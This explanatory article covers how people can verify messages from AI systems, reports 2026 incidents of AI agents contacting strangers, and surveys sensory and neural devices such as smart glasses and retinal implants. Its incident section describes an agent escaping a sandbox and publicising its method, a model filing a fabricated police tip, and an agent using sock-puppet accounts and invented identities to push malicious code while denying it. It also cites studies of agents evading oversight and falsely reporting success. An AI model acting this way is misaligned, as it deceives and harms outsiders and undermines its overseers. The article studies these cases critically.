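# Direct communication from AI systems to people: reaching the senses and the brain, and verifying who sent a message

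## What is a channel, and what is lost when an AI goes around it?

Direct communication from an AI system to a person is contact that bypasses the app, screen or account through which people normally hear from such a system. An AI might send an email nobody asked for, or its output might reach the eyes, ears or nervous system through a headset or an implant. The subject draws on computer security, where engineers have worked for decades on how a receiver can establish where a message came from. It also draws on the study of perception, because someone who receives a signal as an experience may have little else to inspect. Some forms of direct communication have already happened and some of the technology is on sale, but an AI that writes sentences into a person's sight through an implant is still only a prospect.

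Here, a channel is the route a message takes from sender to receiver, including every device and account on the way. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, Claude Shannon called the channel "merely the medium used to transmit the signal", such as a pair of wires or a beam of light. He treated the transmitter, the receiving equipment and the destination (the person or thing the message is intended for) as separate parts. That division is useful for studying how much a wire can carry. But someone deciding whether to trust a message also has to consider the equipment at both ends, because a faulty or hostile device there can alter or fabricate the message.

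### Where a person can check an ordinary message

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a question on a phone. The model runs on a company server and produces text, the server sends it over an encrypted connection, and the app displays it. The user can check something at each stage.

The AI's answer appears inside an account that the user opened. OpenAI advises account holders to turn on multi-factor authentication, check for activity they do not recognise and, if in doubt, log out of all devices. Turning on multi-factor authentication does not remove an intruder who is already logged in; that requires a password reset. Logging out of all devices can take up to 30 minutes to work.

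When a message arrives outside the app, the recipient can check the sender's address. OpenAI publishes the five email domains, the social media accounts and the telephone number it uses. Comparing an address with this list catches crude forgeries, but the address's appearance alone reveals little, since one of the genuine domains, c-openai.com, looks much like something a forger would register. Telephone numbers are worse evidence because scammers can change the name and number that appear on the recipient's phone, according to the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency.

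A channel also includes a device and a stored copy of the message. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workplace's retention policy removes them. The user can therefore open the same conversation on a second device, and if the two screens disagree, something is wrong with one of the devices. The copy also preserves the exact words for anyone who investigates later. Temporary chats don't enter the user's history unless the user saves them, but the company may keep its own copy for up to 30 days, which the user has no ordinary way to open.

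Text also stays on the screen, so the user can read it twice, think about it overnight, or show it to a friend. The FTC treats pressure to act immediately as a common sign of fraud, and advises anyone under such pressure to tell another person what happened before doing anything else.

None of these checks is conclusive, and a competent impostor tries to defeat several at once. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes people who, since at least 2023, have posed as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. They open with a subject the target knows well and almost immediately suggest moving to another messaging app. The FBI says a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Its main remedy is an out-of-band check, which means confirming the message by a second route that the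 sender does not control. It advises targets to find a phone number for the supposed caller independently and call it. The source of that number matters, because criminals have also used AI-generated videos and imitation websites to impersonate staff of the FBI's own complaint centre for internet crime.

### Two ways round the channel

An AI makes out-of-channel contact when it leaves its normal channel and uses an ordinary route that its operators did not give it or did not foresee, such as an email account, a web form or a comment on a public site. This has happened at least once. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that tried to reach real people through a file-transfer service during a test whose designers had left internet access open.

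An AI system that makes contact outside its channel bypasses the limits its operators set on whom it may address and where. The recipient still gets a fairly normal email, which has a sender's address, stays in the mailbox, and can be forwarded to a colleague. The recipient loses only the checks that depend on a company having set up the route in advance, such as looking for the address on a published list.

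A direct-perception channel delivers a signal to the senses, nerves or brain, so that the person experiences the message instead of reading it on a separate device. The wearer may have given full permission by buying the device, installing the assistant and asking for its messages. The problem is instead that the wearer has fewer places to check the message.

Smart glasses only just fall into this category. Meta sells a pair with a small colour display in the right lens that shows messages, alerts and answers to the wearer's questions. Meta says only about 2% of the display's light leaks outward, and when a reviewer for UploadVR asked people nearby at the launch event, none could tell whether the display was on. Buyers want that privacy, with good reason, but it also means a friend standing beside the wearer cannot glance over and read the message. Other glasses have no screen and must deliver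 messages as sound. They include Google's first Android XR models, which Rutherford (2026) tried out in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*.

The two kinds of bypass can occur separately or together. An unrequested email from an AI breaks a rule but leaves most checks in place. An authorized assistant in someone's glasses leaves fewer checks, even though it breaks no rule. Both kinds would occur in the hypothetical case of an AI reaching a person through an implant it had no permission to use.

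### Three questions, and the vocabulary for answering them

However a message arrives, the recipient needs to know who sent it, whether it was changed on the way, and whether to believe it. Security engineers have good tools for checking the first two, but people often mistakenly conclude that a message should be believed because it passed one of these checks.

Authentication means establishing who sent a message, or answering the question "Who said that?", as the computer scientist Butler Lampson puts it in *Computer Security in the Real World*. In most authentication on the internet, a human proves their identity to a machine. The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, therefore defines the term as a user proving control of a password, a device or something similar tied to an account. When an AI contacts a person, the person is the one who needs proof. NIST also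 records a broader definition, "establishing the validity of a transmission, message, or originator", which fits this case better.

A message has integrity if it has not been changed in transit. Integrity is separate from authentication, because a warning that loses the word "not" along the way still came from its real sender. Authorization is permission for a known sender to do a particular thing. A railway might authorize a system to announce delays but not to stop trains. When a correctly identified AI contacts someone outside its channel, only authorization has failed, because the recipient knows who sent the message but the AI had no permission to send it.

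Encryption scrambles a message so that only holders of a key, in practice a very large number, can read it. In older systems, the sender and receiver share one secret key. In public-key cryptography, each party has a matched pair of keys: a secret key that they never share (NIST's term is "private key") and a public key that anyone may have. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message that only the secret key can unscramble. The owner can also compute a number, called a digital signature, from a message and the secret key. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message, and the check fails if somebody has altered the message.

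According to NIST, a digital signature protects a message's authenticity and integrity, and helps to stop the sender from later denying the message. It does not hide the contents or prevent replay, in which someone copies a genuine message and sends it again at another time. If someone resent a real warning about last winter's train this morning, its signature would still be valid. The recipient could detect the replay from the signed text only if it included a date or something else that tied it to the original occasion.

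Encryption gives less assurance about the sender than many people suppose. It protects a message between the two ends of a conversation but doesn't establish who, or what, is at either end. NIST asks designers to assume that a network is open to eavesdropping and impersonation at any point between the parties, and encryption is a response to that danger. The impostors in the FBI's account move their targets to encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, where the encryption can work as intended and keep outsiders from reading a conversation with a fraudster.

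A successful check shows only that the holder of a certain secret key signed the message. Keys, as Lampson remarks, have no meaning to people, so somebody has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular sender. In Lampson's example, an Intel employee named Alice opens a project page at Microsoft. The key that protects her connection stands for a temporary key on her computer, which stands for the key on her smart card. Intel certifies that the card's key is hers, Microsoft's records list her in the project group, and the page admits members of that group. The page has good grounds for letting Alice in only if every link in this chain of trust holds.

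Lampson noticed that an ordinary program cannot make statements until somebody loads it into a machine and runs it. The same is true of an AI system, so anyone who accepts that "system X" produced a sentence is also trusting the machine that ran X and whoever reported that it did. Engineers have partial remedies for this problem, but the recipient of a message sees only a name.

A cryptographic key cannot show whether a message should be believed. A message can come from the apparent sender and arrive unaltered, yet still be mistaken or dishonest.

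### One sentence by three routes

Suppose a passenger on a railway platform receives the message "I am system X, do not board the train." X is a well-known AI, but the passenger has not arranged to receive warnings from it. The message could arrive by email, in the lens of smart glasses, or through a future visual implant that makes its user see written words that are not in front of them. The table lists the checks that remain in each case.

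| Check | Email | Smart glasses | Future visual implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The mail provider holds records of the delivery | The wearer's account, if the message passed through it | Only if the maker ties messages to an account |
| Address | Visible, and open to comparison with a published list | Only as the glasses display it | None, unless a separate device shows it |
| Device | Open the same email on another device | Take the glasses off and see whether the words vanish | No removal; perhaps an off switch |
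| Stored copy | In the mailbox | Only if the glasses or a paired phone keep one | Only if the device keeps a log |
| Delay | Wait and reread | Wait; rereading depends on a copy | Wait, perhaps with only a memory to return to |
| Another person | Can read the email | Can try the glasses on, if the words are still there | Can only hear a description or read a log |

With the email, the passenger can make every check in the column in a few minutes. Passing them all would not prove that X wrote it, but an impostor would have to deceive the passenger in several places. With the glasses, most of the evidence comes through the glasses themselves. The same software draws the words "system X" in the lens and any sender's name beside them. Taking the glasses off is an easy way to establish that the words came from the glasses, but it doesn't show who put them there. Lampson calls all the hardware,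 software and settings on which a system's security depends the "trusted computing base", and argues that a smaller one is better. For the wearer, it includes nearly everything in the frame.

Some of the losses in the implant column result from choices that a manufacturer could reverse. Sending a copy of every message to the user's phone, with the sender's address and the result of a signature check, would restore several rows. It would not fully restore the last one, because a second person who reads those copies learns only what the device received or delivered. The user may have seen something different, which nobody else can observe.

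In this example, the delay caused by checking a message can help the sender. A customer can wait a day before paying a suspicious bill and lose nothing to the fraudster in the meantime, but a passenger who stays on the platform to investigate is doing what the message asked for as long as the investigation takes. Someone who only wants the passenger to miss the train can therefore succeed with a message that the passenger doubts but thinks is worth checking.

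The passenger can still make an out-of-band check with all three routes, and on the platform this is easy because they can ask a member of the railway's staff. The answer will be about the train rather than the identity of X, but the train is arguably what the passenger most needs to know about. The form of the check matters more as the device comes closer to the senses. Software that can draw a sentence in someone's view might also be able to draw over the departures board, so a passenger with a visual implant would do better to ask aloud and listen to the reply.

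## Have AI systems already contacted people through channels nobody gave them?

Yes, there are at least four documented cases from 2026 in which an AI agent sent a message to someone who was not expecting it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The messages were sent by email, a web form, a file-transfer service and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None reached anyone's senses or nervous system directly, so they resemble the passenger's email more than the words in the glasses or the implant. The cases differ in how much the operators had asked for and in whether the sender admitted to being an AI.

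### Unexpected emails to researchers

In late February, Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who works on AI ethics, received an email headed "A note from an unusual reader". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, reports that it asked about Shevlin's paper on whether AI models can tell if they are conscious. The email began like ordinary academic correspondence, but in the second paragraph the writer introduced itself as a large language model.

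Shevlin posted about the email online, and more AI agents soon wrote with follow-up questions about the post. The Tom's Guide article *This isn't a Turing test scenario* describes agents writing to other researchers on the same subject.

Nobody claimed the first agent for most of a month. Then Alexander Yue, a student of physics and computer science at Stanford, said on X that he had built it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Yue wrote the agent in 306 lines of code and gave it a lasting memory, web access and limited credit. He let it choose its own activities and character. It noted that its resources were limited, turned to philosophy papers and eventually emailed several researchers. Yue had chosen the tools and the very open instruction, but by his account the agent chose the recipients and the subject itself.

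Until Yue came forward, Shevlin's only evidence that an AI had written the email was the claim in the email itself. A person could have typed the same words as a joke, or edited a model's draft. An AI author became much more likely once Yue identified himself as the builder and described a program that could have done this, but that is still one person's account of his own experiment. The follow-up emails were harder to judge, since anyone who had read Shevlin's post could have imitated the first one.

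The choice of subject is also weak evidence that the model was spontaneously interested in its own mind. Futurism quotes someone who replied to Shevlin's post, arguing that Claude, the model behind the email, was in effect following instructions to play an assistant unsure of its own consciousness. With other instructions, it "could equally well adopt a dramatically different persona". Yue's prompt, which asked the agent who it would become, probably pushed it in the same direction.

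The second email went to a researcher testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic describes the test in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. A software-simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a closed-off computer and find a way to message the researcher. The model did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park.

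The simulated user had asked the model to contact the researcher, but the model found its own route, since the computer was supposed to reach only a few approved services. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public. Anthropic interprets this as an effort by the model to demonstrate its success. These posts were arguably worse than the email, because the researcher already knew about the test and a stranger who came across the posts would not.

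The escape was also limited. The closed-off computer was separate from the system that ran the model, and the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal services.

### A witness who did not exist

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, another of Anthropic's models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, through a public website that collects information on such cases. It claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the case's page, and asked the police to get in touch. The model had made up the sighting, and the page gave no description of the killer.

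Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything destructive. The instructions did not bar it from submitting forms. Filling in the form is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form, and it required a witness's account.

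Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic called. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded for investigation.

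Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the tip alongside several other kinds of misbehaviour and says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is accurate for Philadelphia, but the outcome there depended on the tip being marked as spam. If a detective had read it and believed it, the police might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist, or for a suspect nobody had seen.

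The company attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explanation fits the tip badly, because no restriction blocked the model and it was making up its own task. The simpler explanation is that the model treated a live police form as material for an exercise. Fortune reports a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

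### One agent under several names

The most elaborate deception began on 25 July, a week after the Philadelphia tip, in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute was comparing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do.

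AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Not all of the actions involved contacting a person, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched GitHub for words connected with its exercise and found a real software project, which it wrongly took to be part of the test. SC Media reports that it made this mistake because the developer's email address used a domain name it had already seen inside the simulated network. The agent then proposed a change to the project's code with malicious code hidden in it. The change would take effect only if one of the project's maintainers approved it, so the agent began trying to persuade them.

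Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a summary of the episode from AISI's technical report. The agent created a second GitHub account, which it used to pose as another person and endorse the code. It emailed both maintainers under invented identities and sent five file transfers. When an outside user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used its second account to back up the denial. According to AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to post the supporting comment a few minutes later so it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

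A maintainer who doubted the code and sensibly looked for a second opinion on the same page would have found one written by the same agent. Anyone can open several GitHub accounts, so a different name is poor evidence of a different sender, and a second opinion on the same page is not an out-of-band check.

The deception failed. A maintainer refused the change, and the suspicious outsider had opened the code in an isolated environment made for such material, although the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The agent was still running and able to argue back when the outsider noticed the attack, so the outsider noticed it before the institute did. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, because unusual data was leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no real-world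 harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

The test setup may partly explain this behavior. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people or to avoid manipulating them, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need such instructions. In some runs it had also given them the wrong task description, which made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route. The wrong description can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the correct one sometimes misbehaved too.

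After reading the prompt that AISI published, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes but broken no rules. A reader's comment under the post quotes a line of the prompt that encouraged the agents to try other methods if the first one failed. Schneier's description fits all four cases of 2026 fairly well, since no operator is known to have explicitly told an agent not to contact outsiders. But it covers only the operator's rules. GitHub confirmed that some of the Mythos 5 agent's actions violated GitHub's terms of service, and the maintainers had never agreed to take part in a test.

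It is much less clear whether the agent recognized that the maintainers were real people. AISI calls the evidence mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the technical report includes passages in which the agent weighs whether its surroundings are real. NeuralTrust, a security company, highlights the report's finding that when a long-running agent condenses its notes to save space, a suspicion that somebody might be a real person can become a flat statement that they are part of the simulation.

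### Who could tell that an AI was writing

In each case, the best evidence that an AI had sent the message came from whoever was running the AI. AISI read the transcripts of its test runs, Anthropic found the police tip in an internal review, and Shevlin had to wait to hear from Yue. The recipients had no comparable records and had to go by a name, an address and the text itself, although there are technical ways to let a recipient check a sender's origin.

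Shevlin's correspondent said it was an AI, and the supposed witness in Philadelphia implied that it was a person, but neither recipient could test the claim by reading the text more carefully. The Mythos 5 agent edited its own public posts after the outsider's warning to make them look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes that independent records matter more when an agent can rewrite the evidence of what it did, and suggests that organisations keep logs that their agents cannot alter.

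Not knowing the sender did less damage than one might expect, because people could still judge what the message asked them to do. A reviewer can reject a change to a program because it contains malicious code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Judging the content is a much weaker defence against a false witness statement, because the value of a statement depends on somebody having been there. An expert has nothing to check in a false sighting unless it contains a slip like the one Haiku 4.5 made when it referred to a description that was not on the page.

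The four cases are also unlikely to be the only ones. They became public because an operator investigated, an outsider reported a problem or the agent identified itself. If an agent's message passed for an ordinary person's and the operator never reviewed the agent's records, probably nobody would find out. The Philadelphia tip nearly escaped discovery, as it went unnoticed for ten weeks on a site run by the police.

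### Were these cases artefacts of testing?

There is a good argument that the systems were given these channels. Three of the four cases happened during tests, and the fourth was a student's experiment. AISI says that its combination of open internet access and disabled filters does not reflect how the public uses these models, and that it has no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets.

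Research on how agents behave in tests gives this argument some support. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent must respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results substantially. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a test may therefore behave worse than it would in real use. This seems to be roughly what happened when the Mythos 5 agent mistook a stranger's project for part of its puzzle.

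Serious incidents also appear to be rare. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests and attacked real systems. Anthropic found four, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Because the search covered attacks on computers, not messages to strangers, it can't be used to estimate how often AI systems contact people through channels nobody gave them.

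The argument is weaker when used to excuse an agent because it believed it was in a test. Anthropic examined those security incidents in September and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found what it called recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. If a model explains away signs that people are real, the error lies in the model as well as the test, and it could recur wherever an agent has reason to doubt that its surroundings are real. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had sent the model to real web pages, so there was no simulation for it to be confused about.

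Some related behaviour has occurred in ordinary work. The Mythos Preview system card reports a few dozen significant incidents during Anthropic's internal use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and published it on GitHub against that person's wishes. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them, and of misrepresenting success in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which resembles the false endorsement on GitHub on a smaller scale. The agents mostly misled the people they worked for, and the study does not show them seeking out strangers.

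Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how often an agent in normal use contacts someone it shouldn't, and better tests may not provide one soon. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural audits, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

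Yue's agent is the hardest of the four to attribute to laboratory conditions. It was an experiment, but a competent programmer could repeat it with a few hundred lines of code and a modest budget. The agent sent a polite email and stated its origin in the second paragraph. Someone who wanted an agent to pose as a human would only need to change its instructions.

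## Which devices can put a signal into a person's senses or brain today?

All four agents reached people through ordinary screens. Devices that bring a message closer to the nervous system are on sale, but most only send light or sound to a working eye or ear. Cochlear implants carry speech to the auditory nerve, a new retinal implant helps some blind people read, and a few people have seen simple shapes when researchers stimulated the surface of their brains. No known device can put the meaning of a sentence, or a belief, into someone's mind.

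### Glasses and headsets

Smart glasses are the most widespread of the newer devices. EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that makes Meta's glasses, reported selling more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most had no display, but one model shows text that seems to float in front of the wearer.

A mixed-reality headset adds computer-made objects to the wearer's view of the real surroundings. Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 do this by filming the room and redrawing it on small screens in front of the eyes. This lets them also cover a real object or leave it out, whereas clear glasses can only add light to what the wearer already sees. Several companies sell such headsets, but reliable sales figures are scarce. The Verge reported in 2023 that Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets, many of them older models designed mainly to show a virtual scene instead of the room.

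### Sound from a distance

A directional loudspeaker can reach someone who isn't wearing a device. It sends out a narrow beam of ultrasound, which is too high-pitched to hear. The air distorts the beam, which produces audible sound along its path. A person standing in the beam hears a voice that someone a few steps away may barely notice, though the second person can check by stepping into the beam. Museums and shops use these loudspeakers to keep the sound of an exhibit or advertisement in one spot. In 2007 a billboard in New York used one to play whispers to pedestrians, to promote a television series about ghosts.

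Pulsed microwaves can also make people hear sounds. In 1961 the American scientist Allan Frey reported that people exposed to radar pulses, including some with hearing loss, heard buzzing, clicking or hissing that seemed to come from inside or just behind the head. Other laboratories have reproduced the effect. The usual explanation is that each pulse warms the tissue of the head by roughly a millionth of a degree, which makes the tissue expand very quickly. This expansion creates a pressure wave that travels to the inner ear, so the person hears a real sound that starts inside their own head.

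The evidence that microwaves can carry recognisable speech is thin. In a 1975 review in *American Psychologist*, Don Justesen described an experiment by Joseph Sharp and Mark Grove of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. They converted recordings of spoken digits into microwave pulses, exposed themselves to the pulses, and could tell the words apart. The voice sounded like that of a person with an artificial larynx. According to Justesen, they did not try sentences because longer messages would have needed energy close to the safety limit of the time.

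The result is physically plausible because a rapid series of clicks can imitate some features of speech. But the experimenters served as the listeners and knew the short list of words in advance. The account is also second-hand and gives no count of correct and incorrect answers. No known published experiment has shown a listener understanding an unfamiliar sentence this way. A voice with no visible source has many more likely explanations, including an ordinary loudspeaker and a hallucination.

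### The implant that already carries speech

A cochlear implant helps people with severe hearing loss by doing the work of damaged cells in the inner ear. A processor worn behind the ear picks up sound with a microphone, divides it into bands of pitch, and sends the result by radio through the skin to an implanted receiver. A row of electrodes, usually 12 to 22, then stimulates the auditory nerve at different points along the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear, where position corresponds to pitch. New users often describe voices as mechanical or squeaky. After practice, many can follow a conversation without reading lips, although music and noisy rooms remain difficult.

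Surgeons had placed more than a million cochlear implants by 2022, according to the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. The number of recipients is smaller because some people have one in each ear. Many current sound processors can play audio directly from a phone, so a user can hear an AI assistant's spoken answer through electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve, without any sound in the room.

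The cochlear implant is the clearest example of a device people use every day that produces perceptions by sending signals directly into the nervous system. But it delivers a sentence only as sound, which the user has to understand as they would any other speech. The user can stop the sound by taking off the external processor.

### How PRIMA sends an image to the retina

A retinal implant stimulates surviving cells in the retina to produce artificial vision. PRIMA, made by the American company Science Corporation, is for people with geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration. Geographic atrophy destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina, which people need for reading and recognising faces. The cells that normally receive their signals often survive, and PRIMA stimulates these surviving cells.

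A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket-sized computer processes the picture. The wearer can adjust the contrast and magnify the image up to 12 times. A projector in the glasses then shines the processed picture into the eye as near-infrared light, which the wearer's remaining natural vision doesn't detect.

The light falls on a chip that a surgeon has placed under the retina. The chip is 2 millimetres square and 30 micrometres thick, and has 378 pixels (Modern Retina, *PRIMAvera study*, 2026). In a Stanford article (2026), Daniel Palanker, who designed the chip, compares each pixel to a small solar panel. The pixels turn light into pulses of current, so the chip needs no battery or wire. The pulses stimulate the retina's bipolar cells, which normally receive signals from the light-sensitive cells. From there the signal follows the usual route through the retina and optic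 nerve to the brain.

Patients start training about a month after surgery. They see the artificial image in black and white, without shades of grey, alongside any natural peripheral vision they still have. The chip can show only a few legible letters at a time.

The chip responds to whatever pattern the glasses project, whether or not it comes from the camera, so the same equipment could in principle show a line of text from an AI. No public report describes anyone using PRIMA that way. PRIMA would be easier to check than the implant in the railway example, because a user who took off the glasses would stop seeing the text.

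### What the PRIMA trial found

*Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) reported the main trial. Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people, and the researchers compared each person's eyesight a year later with their eyesight before surgery. The trial had no separate control group. The researchers had defined a meaningful improvement as at least 0.2 on the standard logarithmic scale of eyesight, or two lines on an eye chart.

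Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 (81%) improved by at least that much while using the glasses. Another six participants were not tested because three had died, one had withdrawn, and two were unavailable. If all six were counted as not improving, the success rate would be 68%. Natural peripheral vision stayed about the same on average.

The operation carries risks. Nineteen participants had 26 serious adverse events between them, most within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early events cleared up within another two months. Modern Retina reports that four of the 26 were severe, including a retinal detachment and a hole in the central retina.

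The improvement also falls well short of normal sight. On average, participants could read about 25 more letters on the chart, but Retinal Physician's *PRIMA implant shows clinical potential* puts their average final eyesight at around 20/400, meaning they could read at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can read at 400 feet. The chip's pixels limit its resolution to about 20/420, so participants who did much better relied on magnification. The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much participants would have gained from an ordinary electronic magnifier and the same amount of practice. Still, 84% said they used the device for reading at home, which is good evidence that it was useful outside the clinic.

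Science Corp. (2026) has since announced three-year results. The average gain had risen to 29 letters, and 14 of the 18 people tested had gained at least 15. However, the original group had 38 people, and those who still find a device useful are probably more willing to return for tests. The results therefore suggest that the benefit can last but do not establish that the device works better with time.

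PRIMA received its European safety certification in July 2026, which allows Science Corp to sell it in 30 countries. It is also on sale in Britain. Stan (2026) reports in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* that the company is still seeking approval in the United States. The company planned dozens of commercial implants in 2026 and about 200 in 2027, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026). Even if it has kept to this plan, PRIMA probably has users in the low hundreds at most.

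Companies can stop supporting an implant after it reaches the market. Second Sight stopped producing Argus II, an earlier retinal implant, in 2019, which left users with a discontinued device in their eyes (Garry's List, *Blind people can read again*).

### Implants in the visual cortex

PRIMA cannot help someone whose retina or optic nerve no longer works at all. An implant in the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes sight, bypasses both. Electrical stimulation there makes people see small flashes of light, called phosphenes. The review *Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* describes a 1968 experiment in which Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin implanted electrodes in a blind woman, who then saw light in the left half of her field of vision.

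The most advanced American project with published details of human recipients is the Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP), developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026) reports that surgeons have implanted it in three people, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The third received 34 small wireless stimulators with 544 electrodes in total. The developers compare what users see to looking through the holes of a colander. The implant does not let users read, watch television or recognise a relative's face, and they still need a cane or guide dog. The team next wants to test whether it helps with everyday tasks outside the laboratory.

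Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has a competing device called Blindsight that it has not yet implanted in anyone. A camera would send images wirelessly to an implant in the visual cortex. Musk once suggested that the first operation could take place in early 2026, according to Insight News' *Musk says Neuralink could restore vision to blind next year*. In November he said the device was "ready from an engineering standpoint" and waiting only for regulators, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* reports. On 4 December, Delgado (2026), in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*, still described the first implant as coming "soon".

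Neuralink's published demonstrations are simulations in which groups of bright dots form letters. Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* points out that the company has released no human results, and that nobody has yet shown whether Blindsight can help people born blind. The US regulator has designated Blindsight a "breakthrough device", which speeds up review but is not approval.

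Dots of light may also combine less neatly than they do in the simulations. *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020) reports that one participant saw two large blobs instead of five separate dots when five electrodes were stimulated at once. Those electrodes rested on the surface of the brain. ICVP's electrodes penetrate the tissue and can stimulate smaller areas, which may keep the dots separate. Experiments in monkeys with about a thousand penetrating electrodes support this, but evidence in humans is still scarce.

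### Drawing letters on the brain

Beauchamp and colleagues got round this problem by stimulating electrodes one after another. They compared the method to tracing a letter on someone's palm. Several fingertips pressed down together in the shape of a Z feel like a vague patch of pressure, but a Z traced with one fingertip is easy to recognise. By dividing the current between two neighbouring electrodes, the researchers could also make flashes appear between them, so that the participant saw a moving spot draw a line.

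The method worked in both sighted and blind participants. One blind participant correctly named 37 of 40 patterns drawn from a set of four, and identified one as "N as in Nancy". Another named 14 of 15 from a set of five. This is probably the closest anyone has come to writing text into human vision through the brain, although participants saw letter-like shapes one at a time, not words.

The researchers also tested how quickly one blind participant could recognise shapes, and their figures make it possible to estimate a data rate. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among N equally likely shapes therefore carries log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two shapes and about 1.58 for three. Mistakes reduce this amount. If the participant is right with probability p, and the mistakes are spread evenly over the other shapes, each shape carries:

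log₂ N + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / (N − 1)] bits

In the faster test, the participant reported whether a line moved up or down. They were right 26 times out of 30, an accuracy (p) of 0.87, so each line carried about 0.43 bits. At 86 lines a minute, that is 0.6 bits per second. The slower test used three shapes.

| Shapes | Speed | Correct answers | Rate without errors | Rate after errors |
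|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line moving up or down | 86 per minute | 26 of 30 | 1.4 bits per second | 0.6 bits per second |
| C, U or backward C | 30 per minute | 33 of 36 | 0.8 bits per second | 0.5 bits per second |

Reading print delivers about 24 bits per second, some 40 times as much as the better result in the table. Adults typically read about 240 English words a minute, or around 24 characters a second if each word takes up six characters including its space. In 1951 Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. His estimate had a wide range, so reading could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 times as fast as that result.

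The method may be capable of more than the experiment showed, because the participant had to say each answer aloud, and in the faster test the stimulation took only 200 of every 700 milliseconds. But the calculation is based on a few dozen trials with one person, who had to choose from only two or three shapes.

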